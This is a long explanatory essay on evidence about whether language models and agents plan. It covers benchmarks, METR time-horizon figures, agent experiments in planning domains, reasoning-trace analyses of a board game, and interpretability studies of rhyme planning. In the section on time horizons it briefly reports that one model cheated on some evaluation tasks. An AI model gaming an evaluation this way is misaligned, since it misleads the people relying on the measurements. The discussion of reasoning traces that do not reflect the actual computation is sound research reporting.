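| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | Only unstacking A from B |
| Progression | What would an action change? | Unstacking A leaves the hand holding A and B clear |
| Validation | Where does a faulty plan fail? | "Pick up B, stack B on A" fails at the first step |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Unstacking A from B |
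| Justification | Which steps of a plan are unnecessary? | Unstacking A and putting it straight back on B |
| Fact reachability | Which fact can never become true? | A is on A |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become possible? | Stacking A on A |
| Landmarks | Which fact must become true in every valid plan? | The hand is holding B |

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues used these tasks for their study of eleven open models, which found two underlying abilities. They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If planning were one ability, the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly would be

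$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right half the time.

With two abilities, there are two ways to combine them. They could add up, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. Or a correct answer could require both, in which case the probabilities multiply:

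$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}).$$

Suppose both difficulties are 0 and a model has abilities of 3 and −1. Under the multiplying formula, it succeeds with probability $0.95 \times 0.27 \approx 0.26$. Doubling its stronger ability to 6 raises this only to about 0.27, because the product can't exceed the weaker ability's factor. If the formula added the abilities instead, the model would succeed with probability of about 0.88 with its original abilities.

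The formula that multiplies the two abilities fitted the answers best after the researchers allowed for its extra parameters, but the improvement was modest. It correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back from the fitting, compared with 84.7% for a formula with a single ability. The formula that adds the two abilities predicted answers hardly better than the single-ability formula.

Only the ability that Huang and colleagues call *operational reasoning* improved with model size and longer reasoning traces. Applicability, progression and validation mainly depend on it. The two reachability tasks and landmarks mainly depend on the other ability, *structural enumeration*. Giving a model files to record the states it had visited didn't improve structural enumeration either.

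When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the reachable facts, its accuracy on fact reachability rose from 57% to 70%. When they instead asked it to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the programs described the problem wrongly or missed states.

Yes-or-no questions can hide this weakness. On action reachability, the models were right more than 60% of the time when asked whether a given action was impossible, but 3% of the time when they had to name an impossible action themselves. The higher figure shows little ability, because guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Kokel and colleagues' test avoids this problem by asking open-ended questions.

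The largest of these open models had only 27 billion parameters, so much larger ones may do better. GPT-5's perfect score on Spanner does not establish that larger models have overcome the weakness. In Spanner, a worker who walks past a spanner can never go back for it, but a model that always picks up every spanner never has to work out what is still within reach.

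## Does finishing a long task with tools show that an agent planned?

Most people who use agents never ask them for a plan. They describe a job, give the agent its tools and look at the result. Some of these jobs are now very large. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

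Finishing the rewrite doesn't prove that the agent planned. A person who started without a plan would probably soon be stuck, because a program of that size has many parts that depend on one another. But the engineer may have done some of the planning. Bun also had automated tests, which could show whether a rewritten part still behaved like the old one. An agent that can test its work and undo its mistakes might get a long way by fixing whatever fails next.

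### What time horizons measure

The best-known figures on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results:

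$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the formulas for planning ability, $t$ is how long the task takes a human expert, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability of success is one half.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
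| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring | June 2026 |

The later figures are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

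Agents are finishing longer tasks, and this trend is more certain than the time horizon of any individual model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but changed the time it takes horizons to double by less than 10%. METR (2026) also judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked.

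However, the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how much planning it needs. In six attempts at each task that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So something other than length must make some of these tasks much harder for it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI models, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length.

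METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. To do this, an agent needs a good record of its past attempts, but it doesn't necessarily need to work out what it will do several steps later.

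### Success by trial and correction

If an agent has to get 100 steps right and chooses correctly 80% of the time, its chance of getting all of them right without feedback is $0.8^{100}$, or about one in five billion. If a test catches each mistake immediately and the agent can undo it and choose again, it will finish after an average of $100/0.8 = 125$ choices, without ever having to think beyond the next step.

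If five of the 100 steps are irreversible, the agent gets only one attempt at each, so its chance of finishing falls to $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Trial and correction also works less well when the agent discovers mistakes much later, because it may have to redo everything it built on them.

A large program can be changed in far too many ways for today's agents to succeed by making random changes between tests, so an agent that finishes must be good at choosing promising ones. But good choices can come from habit, as when a programmer recognises an error message and knows the usual fix. A programmer who debugs this way may be skilled without planning in the sense of comparing possible futures. An agent that does plan may look the same from outside, because it too will run tests and fix mistakes.

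Agents seem weaker where tests can't guide them. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also looked at abilities that are harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one new task, in which models had to design evaluations for METR's staff. The staff judged none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier.

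*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark results with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

We would expect this if agents relied heavily on feedback, but there are other explanations. Companies train models by rewarding success on tasks that a program can check, so models have had more practice at those tasks. Real work also depends on background knowledge that an agent may lack, and designing a useful evaluation takes judgement about what is worth measuring. An agent could plan well and still fail for any of these reasons.

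### Tasks that reveal whether an agent planned

An agent can compute a whole plan before acting, or it can plan a little, act, look at the result and plan again. Both can count as planning. To show that an agent planned, researchers have to rule out that it only reacted, without considering where its next action would lead.

Finishing a task is stronger evidence of planning when some steps can't be undone. If an agent replacing a company's customer database deletes the old tables before copying the addresses, testing the new database won't recover them. The agent could avoid this by anticipating that it will need the addresses, but an agent that always makes a backup could succeed without anticipating anything, so success doesn't prove planning. A better test is a task where the right first step depends on the particular details. For example, an agent organizing a wedding might have to see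 that paying the band would leave too little for the couple's venue.

The other kind of task has an unreachable goal. For example, an agent might have to make a program pass two tests that contradict each other. If it only reacts to each failure, it may get one test to pass, break the other, and go back and forth until it runs out of time. An agent that works out what both tests require can report that no program will pass both.

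In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published a study that used both kinds. They wrote 50 tasks across five domains, with eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones in each. Three of the domains were familiar from planning research: Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. In the two new domains, the model had to assign internet traffic to servers or hospital patients to beds. For example, a bed is dirty after a patient leaves, so a plan has to allow for cleaning it before the next patient arrives.

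The models read each task in ordinary English, and a validator checked every action against a hidden PDDL version of the task. The study compared two settings. In the offline setting, the model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online setting, it acted as an agent, with some tools for inspecting the situation and others for changing it. The attempt failed if the model tried an action that was impossible at that moment.

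The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All predate the current generation, and none is a reasoning model. The researchers tried six ways of prompting them offline and three agent designs online, for a total of 1,800 attempts.

| Model | Offline, plain request | Offline, best prompting method | Online, best agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40% |
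| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 65% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |

The percentages are for the 40 solvable tasks. Comparing the last two columns slightly favours the offline version, because the best of six results tends to be higher than the best of three. But for every model, even a plain request for a plan did better than the best agent.

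Acting online should never be harder than planning offline in this set-up. An agent can read the full description, write out a plan exactly as it would offline, and then carry it out one action at a time. Nothing unpredictable happens in these domains, so a valid plan will work when carried out. Reading the description took four calls, and the limit was 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was greater. This was enough. For a ten-action plan, the agent would need 15 calls (four to read, ten to act and one to finish), and it had 30. Its lower score must therefore come from how the agent worked.

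The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. About two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Failing to check can't fully explain these failures, because the offline models couldn't check at all and did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the agents committed to one action after another before they had a complete plan.

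If that is right, GPT-4o could often write a valid plan but didn't start by writing one when run in an agent loop. An agent's failure is then weak evidence that its model can't plan.

The systems did even worse on the unsolvable tasks, which they recognised in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). More than half of the correct answers offline were for a single task, in which the robot's grippers could never pick anything up. The systems called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. They treated nearly every task as solvable, as o1-preview had often done with impossible goals in 2024.

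Adding steps for review or comparison didn't help much. In one agent design, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before the agent took it. With the review, 66% of attempts ended in an impossible action, compared with 67% without it, and more attempts ran out of calls. The reviewer had only the same record as the agent and couldn't check the state itself. Offline, a method that made the model compare several continuations of a plan used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain request and lowered the score for three of the four models.

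We can't infer from these results how agents built on 2026 models would do. A reasoning model may work out a complete plan before its first action without being told to, which would remove the main weakness. The study also had only 40 solvable tasks, so a difference between prompting methods had to be at least about 25 percentage points to be statistically clear. Some of the apparent improvements may therefore be real and others luck.

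The rule that one impossible action ends the attempt was also deliberately strict. In ordinary programming, an impossible action usually produces an error message, and the agent tries something else. Letting the agents continue after an error would have made the test easier, but the results would have been weaker evidence about whether they planned.

### Which part of a system plans?

An agent's tools can include a planner or a validator. The work can then be divided between the language model and its tools in several ways, so it isn't obvious what a success shows about the model.

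| Arrangement | What the language model does | What the other program does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | writes the problem in PDDL | searches for a plan | the description is wrong |
| LLM-Modulo | proposes plans | checks them and reports errors | the model never proposes a valid plan |
| Written search parts | writes code for the actions, the goal or a heuristic | searches for a plan | the code is wrong, or the search is too slow |
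| Written solver | writes a procedure for the whole domain | runs the procedure | the procedure fails on some problems |

When a model translates a task for a planner, the planner does all the searching. But the model has to know what each action requires and changes, and working that out is a large part of the task when nobody has written it down. In a method by Guan and colleagues (2023), which Katz and colleagues describe, the model suggests preconditions and effects for one action at a time, and a validator and a person point out mistakes. In a version by Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025) that doesn't need the person, the model writes many possible descriptions of each action, and a program filters and ranks them.

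A sound planner can't correct a bad translation. If the model's translation omits that stacking a block on another makes the lower one no longer clear, the planner may produce a plan that puts two blocks on top of it. That plan would be valid for the problem as written but wouldn't work with the real blocks. Katz and colleagues say that most of these systems use a validator to catch notation errors but seldom deal with deeper ones, such as a missing precondition.

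LLM-Modulo is the arrangement that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model suggests a plan, reliable programs check it, and the model tries again with a list of the errors. The checkers need a correct description of the problem, and how often a plan gets through depends on the model. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of being valid, the chance of at least one valid plan in $k$ attempts is

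$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In the PlanBench tests, GPT-4 solved 35% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 0.2% of the disguised ones. With these values of $p$, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 99% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. Real attempts aren't independent, because a problem the model has already failed is probably a hard one, while the error messages may improve its next attempt. Still, the calculation shows why adding a checker can't make up for a model that almost never produces a valid plan.

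The same idea can make agents safer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend putting a validator between the agent and the world to block impossible actions. The agent would then get an error message instead of failing outright, though the researchers don't know whether their agents would have recovered.

Katz and colleagues argue for using the language model earlier, to build the planner rather than write the plans. Calling a language model for every state in a search is too slow, but if the model writes the code that generates the next states and recognises the goal, an ordinary computer can run it quickly. People can also test and correct the code. Most of the work can then be reused for the next problem in the same domain, whereas a model that writes plans directly has to start again. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote heuristics for competition domains that the planner could use without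 calling a model again.

A model can also write the whole solver. In an early version, the model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The program failed when the strategy was wrong, so a later version has the model write the strategy as an outline of a program and work through it on sample problems before writing the real code. Katz and colleagues think such programs come closer to what realistic agents need than the other methods do. A program can check something before deciding what to do, handle a response that arrives in several pages, and reuse the same code for paying friends, colleagues or flatmates.

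The case is strongest for a company that plans deliveries every day, and weaker for a couple planning one wedding, who would have little use for the planner afterwards. Somebody also has to decide which facts the program should keep track of. Katz and colleagues say that language models have trouble making this decision, and that the existing methods mostly assume it has already been made. For realistic tasks, they think the most promising approach is to combine the methods, using written procedures for some parts and search for the parts that need it.

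One objection to the view that only the planner plans in these systems is that people also plan with tools. A couple who keep their wedding budget in a spreadsheet are still the ones planning the wedding. An engineer who writes a program to schedule trains has done something harder than scheduling one day's trains by hand. By the same reasoning, a language model that writes a correct solver for a whole domain deserves credit for more than writing out the code.

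Tools differ in how much of the planning they do. A driver who draws possible routes on a paper map still works out the route, but a satnav works it out for the driver. A model that translates a request into a form a planner can use is more like the driver with the satnav. A model that writes a heuristic contributes some insight into which states are promising, but the search program still finds the steps. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes the steps and a checker rejects the ones that don't work.

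Changing one part of an agent at a time can help show how much that part affects the results. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that average success offline ranged from 17% to 61% across four models, but only from 28% to 48% across six prompting methods. Online, it ranged from 5% to 37% across models and from 19% to 23% across agent designs. In these systems, which could not call a planner, most of the difference in success came from the choice of language model.

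Which part of a system did the planning matters a great deal for the claim that language models can plan by themselves, though it matters little to someone who only needs a wedding or a delivery route organised, as long as the whole system is reliable. The competition problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved are better evidence for that claim than the rewriting of Bun, because the model solved them with no tools, no feedback and only one attempt.

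## Do language models look ahead before they choose?

The competition results show that recent models can write valid plans, but not whether the models compare possible futures while writing them. To find out, researchers have examined the reasoning that models write before they answer and the activity inside the network as it produces each word.

### Search trees in a board game

Chen and colleagues studied the reasoning that models write while playing four-in-a-row. Van Opheusden's group had already worked out in detail how people play the game, and it probably appears in training data much less often than chess, so models can rely less on memorized games. The researchers had 27 models play each other, four games per pair, for a total of 1,404 games. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took part, but their developers release only summaries of the reasoning traces, so the rest of the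 analysis covers 9,696 traces from 14 other models, including DeepSeek R1.

GPT-5 turned the moves mentioned in each trace into a tree. The first level contains the playing model's possible moves, the second contains the opponent's replies, and so on. To check these trees, a person built trees by hand for 140 traces. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly in 75% of cases and had the same depth in 98.6%. When the trees differed, they typically differed by a single move.

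Models that wrote larger trees won more often. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, considered more moves and did better at the higher of the two levels of reasoning effort it played at.

The deepest line in each tree was 1.78 moves long on average, so the models usually wrote out nothing beyond the opponent's reply. Averages for individual models ranged from 1 to 3.48. The estimate for people is four to six moves, but researchers inferred that from the moves people played, whereas the models' figure counts only what they wrote down. A model might consider a reply without mentioning it.

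Models that considered more first moves won more often. After the researchers controlled for the number of first moves, how deeply a model searched made no measurable difference to how often it won. This is weak evidence that depth doesn't help, because the study covered only 14 models, and those that searched more widely also tended to search more deeply.

### Did the deeper moves affect the choice?

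The researchers then compared several rules for getting from a tree to a move. Each rule uses a score $h(s)$ for a position $s$, based on patterns such as three in a row, much like the formula for human players. In the *full-tree* model, the scores at the ends of the tree determine the values of the positions above them:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the trace goes no further than } s, \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the language model moves next,} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent moves next.} \end{cases}$$

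Here $s'$ stands for each position that the trace considers after $s$. The *myopic* model scores the position right after each possible first move and ignores everything below it, so $V(s) = h(s)$. Both models then predict that the player will choose first move $i$, which leads to position $s_i$, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{V(s_j)}}.$$

Suppose a trace considers one move on the left and one on the right. The left move leads to a position that scores 5, but the opponent has two replies, which would change the score to −3 or 4. The right move leads to a position that scores 3, with replies that would change it to 2 or 3. The full-tree model assumes the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, so the left move is worth −3 and the right move 2. It predicts the right move with more than 99% probability. The myopic model compares 5 with 3 and predicts the left move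 with 88% probability.

The myopic model fitted better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. When only one of the two predicted a move correctly, it was the myopic model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. Van Opheusden's group had found that the full-tree model fitted better for people.

Another rule mixes the two, giving weight $\gamma$ to the deeper positions and $1-\gamma$ to the immediate one. In the example, the right move becomes the better choice once $\gamma$ exceeds $2/7$, or about 0.29. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was close to zero for every language model. When the researchers scored positions with a more general set of patterns, it stayed at zero for ten models but rose to 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. The last weight is substantial, so for at least one model the result depends on the scoring method.

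The name "myopic" also slightly exaggerates how short-sighted the models were. A position scores badly if the opponent already has three in a row, which matters only because of what the opponent could do next. The language models that gave more weight to such threats won more games. They may have avoided some dangers by recognising a pattern, without calculating the opponent's reply.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

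These comparisons can't show that the traces caused the moves. In a further experiment, the researchers deleted some paragraphs from three models' traces and made each model choose again, with almost no room for new reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 had labelled each paragraph by the first move it discussed and how far ahead it went. Deleting only the final decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. The table shows how often the move changed when the researchers also deleted other parts.

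| Deleted along with the final decision | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| The whole discussion of the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, except paragraphs that looked only one move ahead | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, except those and paragraphs about only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

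The discussion of the chosen move clearly mattered, but nearly all of its effect came from the paragraphs about that move alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lines of play but don't act on them.

The deeper analysis could still have influenced the choice through a short verdict. After working through several replies, a model may write a paragraph that mentions only the first move, such as one saying that the move looks strong. That paragraph could remain when the researchers delete the analysis behind it. The experiment therefore shows only that a model doesn't need to reread its deeper analysis to make the same choice. But if the analysis had shaped the verdict in the usual way, the full-tree model should have predicted the moves better than it did.

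It may even be sensible for a model to ignore moves it imagines far ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest that if its representation of the board becomes less reliable with each imagined move, relying on the later ones could make it play worse.

This is the most direct evidence so far about lookahead in written reasoning, and it is mostly negative. But it comes from one game and from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the traces of the strongest players weren't available. The finding is compatible with models writing long Blocksworld plans by then, since solving Blocksworld doesn't require lookahead.

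### Does a trace describe the computation?

If a model can write out a line of play that hardly affects its move, the steps it writes may be a poor record of how it reached its answer. Kambhampati's group tested this by training language models on solved mazes. Each solution came with a trace, a record of the steps that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had taken to find it. A program could then check whether the models' own traces were correct.

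In one experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the researchers kept the correct solutions to the training mazes but swapped some of the traces for traces from other mazes. Swapping a few traces made the trained model less accurate. When they swapped most or all of them, accuracy recovered and sometimes exceeded that of a model trained on correct traces, even though the traces the model wrote were now mostly invalid. The researchers concluded that traces need to be consistent but not meaningful. In a later position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues urged others to stop describing such text as reasoning or thinking.

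The maze result shows that a trace can help even if it has nothing to do with the problem. The models must then have found the route through computation that the trace didn't describe. But these models were trained on irrelevant traces, so it isn't surprising that they wrote them. A large model that is rewarded for correct answers might learn to write steps that it uses.

Quanta Magazine reports two findings about other models. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning under some conditions. A 2025 study of open reasoning models found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in their written reasoning had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

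Kambhampati told the magazine that traces help a model retrieve an answer, much as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory. Related words may help even if they don't describe any reasoning. He thinks describing each step accurately before answering would be harder for a language model than guessing the answer.

OpenAI's Bubeck disagrees. Asked about the company's 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, he said that the model "is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read its published chain of thought. But OpenAI published only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with another model's help. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' full chains of thought private, so outsiders can't test his claim by deleting steps to see whether the answer changes.

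The model can't have retrieved the whole solution to that problem, because nobody had found it before. Kambhampati's hypothesis allows for this, since he thinks models stitch together steps like those in their training data. But the more new results this kind of retrieval can produce, the less clear it is how it differs from reasoning. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question either, because deleting every paragraph about a move might change the choice by removing either the model's evaluation of the move or a reminder that the move exists.

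A model's account of its work can be far from what it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. But the researchers found that it had worked out the approximate size of the sum and its last digit separately, then combined them. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so it wasn't a reasoning trace, but the researchers had to examine the model's internal computations to learn how it had added the numbers.

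### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study the couplet about the carrot. The activity inside a language model consists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so they trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation. This network has 30 million components called *features*, many of which become active for something recognisable, such as a particular word or sound. They could then trace which features had contributed to each word of the couplet. Because the second network is only an approximation, they tested their findings by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

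The first line ends in "grab it", which activated features for words with that sound. Those features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of comparing the hunger to a starving rabbit. The "rabbit" features had also made the model more likely to write "like", which leads to a comparison. Changing these features at any other point had no effect on the rhyme.

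The researchers also added the features for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model would normally have written about the peaceful night, but with "rabbit" added it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

Adding words shows that the model can write towards a word someone else has chosen, even one that doesn't rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that the model plans on its own, because that experiment removed a word it had already represented. These results are strong evidence of latent planning in one model, but they don't show how common it is. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model didn't always plan or because their method missed some of the features.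 They also say the method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Telling planning from improvising

A model could write a rhyming line by improvising, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Nainani and colleagues proposed two criteria for distinguishing planning from improvising. First, some feature must favour a particular later word before the model writes it. Second, suppressing that feature early on must stop the later word from appearing and change at least two of the words leading up to it, including the next one. If the feature matters only immediately before the later word, the model is improvising.

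Experiments that suppress a feature linked to a later word don't always settle whether the model planned that word. If the word already appears in the prompt, the feature may only be responding to it there. If suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense, the change may have disrupted much more than a plan.

By these criteria, the much smaller Gemma-2-2B improvised when given the line about the carrot. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features that favoured "habit" had no effect until the last word. The two models therefore wrote equally good rhymes in different ways, and nobody could have detected the difference from the poems alone.

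Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B had solved. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvising in 11, and did not classify the rest. In one of the 13, the model had to sort pairs by their second value, which Python numbers as 1 because it counts from 0. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens before the model wrote that number, when it was about to write a comma. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

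Before it was trained to follow instructions, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it planned towards two different formulas and followed the wrong one. It wrote the correct formula when the researchers suppressed the wrong plan. So a model can plan in this sense and still get the answer wrong.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

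*What's the Plan?* reaches a different conclusion about small models. It found some planning in all 23 of the open models it tested, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers took the average difference in a model's activity between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, then added it to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. With this change, a model that would have written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

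To check whether the earlier words had changed to suit the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the final word and asked each model to finish what was left. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they use different criteria for planning. Nainani and colleagues look for a specific later word, while *What's the Plan?* requires only that the model favour a family of rhymes. A model could favour lines that can end naturally with an "-ight" word before choosing between "light" and "night".

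In most of the 23 models, the change worked only at the last word of the first line. A change there alters the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, and the model could keep using this record as it writes, without choosing a rhyme in advance. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, the change also worked well at the line break.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran several models on two versions of a first line, for example one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". They copied the activity at one position from the second run into the first and checked whether the model now rhymed with "fear". In Gemma 3 27B, copying the activity at the line break worked 63% of the time. It almost never worked in the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

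In the largest models of all three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. But only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information, while the others still depended on the last word of the first line. As in Hanna and Ameisen's counting example, a successful probe did not prove that the model was planning.

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and found that latent planning became more common with size. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. The finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore may not apply to language models in general. None of these studies include the largest models of 2026, whose internal activity outsiders can't examine.

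### Preparing for later words, on purpose or by accident

A model may use information at a later token without having computed it for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possibilities. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even if it is useless for the next one. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes something to predict the next token, and the result also happens to be useful later.

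Pre-caching is like a couple planning a wedding who write down each guest's address when the reply arrives, only because they will need it for thank-you cards. Breadcrumbs are like the same couple's list of guests' names, which they write to give the caterer a number and later find useful for the seating.

Training on next-token prediction might seem to give a model no reason to pre-cache. But the model's total error is the sum of its errors at every position, $\ell = \sum_i \ell_i$, and training adjusts the computation at each position to reduce the errors at later positions too. If $\theta_i$ stands for the model's parameters as it uses them at position $i$, the full adjustment follows

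$$\nabla \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward the model for preparing for later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed them in what they call *myopic training*, so that each position learned only to predict its own next token. If a model trained this way does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must have been important to the ordinary model's performance.

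The first test used an artificial task designed to require preparation. In one version, the model reads a series of numbers, and each answer is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers $x$. Calculating each sine when its number arrives is much easier than calculating all ten at once. The ordinary model had an error of 0.0074, while the myopic model had an error of 1.26, the same as if it had always answered zero.

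The difference was far smaller for ordinary English. GPT-2, a small model, had a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier words at all had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text without learning to prepare for later words. In further tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

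*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In Gemma 2, the features that most resembled pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting tokens up to five places ahead. The paper concludes that the model's ability to anticipate tokens doesn't come from implicit planning.

That conclusion is too strong if "planning" means what it does in the rhyming studies. When a model writes "an" because it already represents "accountant", the representation helps it predict the next word. Myopic training could therefore teach it, and it would count as a breadcrumb. The same is true of a representation of "rabbit" if it affects how the line begins. People often know how a sentence will end when they write it, so a model can predict their next word better by guessing the ending. Evidence against pre-caching is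 therefore not evidence against latent planning.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, the computation before the first output token was mostly related to the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, that computation also contained a good deal of information about later steps. Ma and Rui found a similar contrast. In general text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from token frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, the probes did far better.

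### Why a rhyme is not yet a search

Settling on "rabbit" at the line break is planning in some of the usual sense, because the model represents a goal before reaching it and the goal affects the steps on the way. But the task is much easier than the three-block problem, where knowing that A should end up on B isn't enough to show that C has to be moved first. To work that out, a planner has to track what each action requires and changes. The writer of a couplet has to keep the line grammatical, but can usually find some way to get from its opening words to the rhyme.

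The rhyming studies don't show models comparing possible futures either. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" available, but there is no evidence that it worked out a line for each and chose the better one.

Researchers have found something closer to lookahead in networks that play games. Nainani and colleagues cite one study that found representations of good moves up to three moves ahead in a chess program, and another that found the sequence of box moves represented in a network trained to play Sokoban. A comparable experiment on a language model could use the three-block problem. Researchers would look for a representation of the later move, putting A on B, when the model decides to lift C. They would then change that representation and see whether the model still lifted C first.

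## Is the disagreement only about words?

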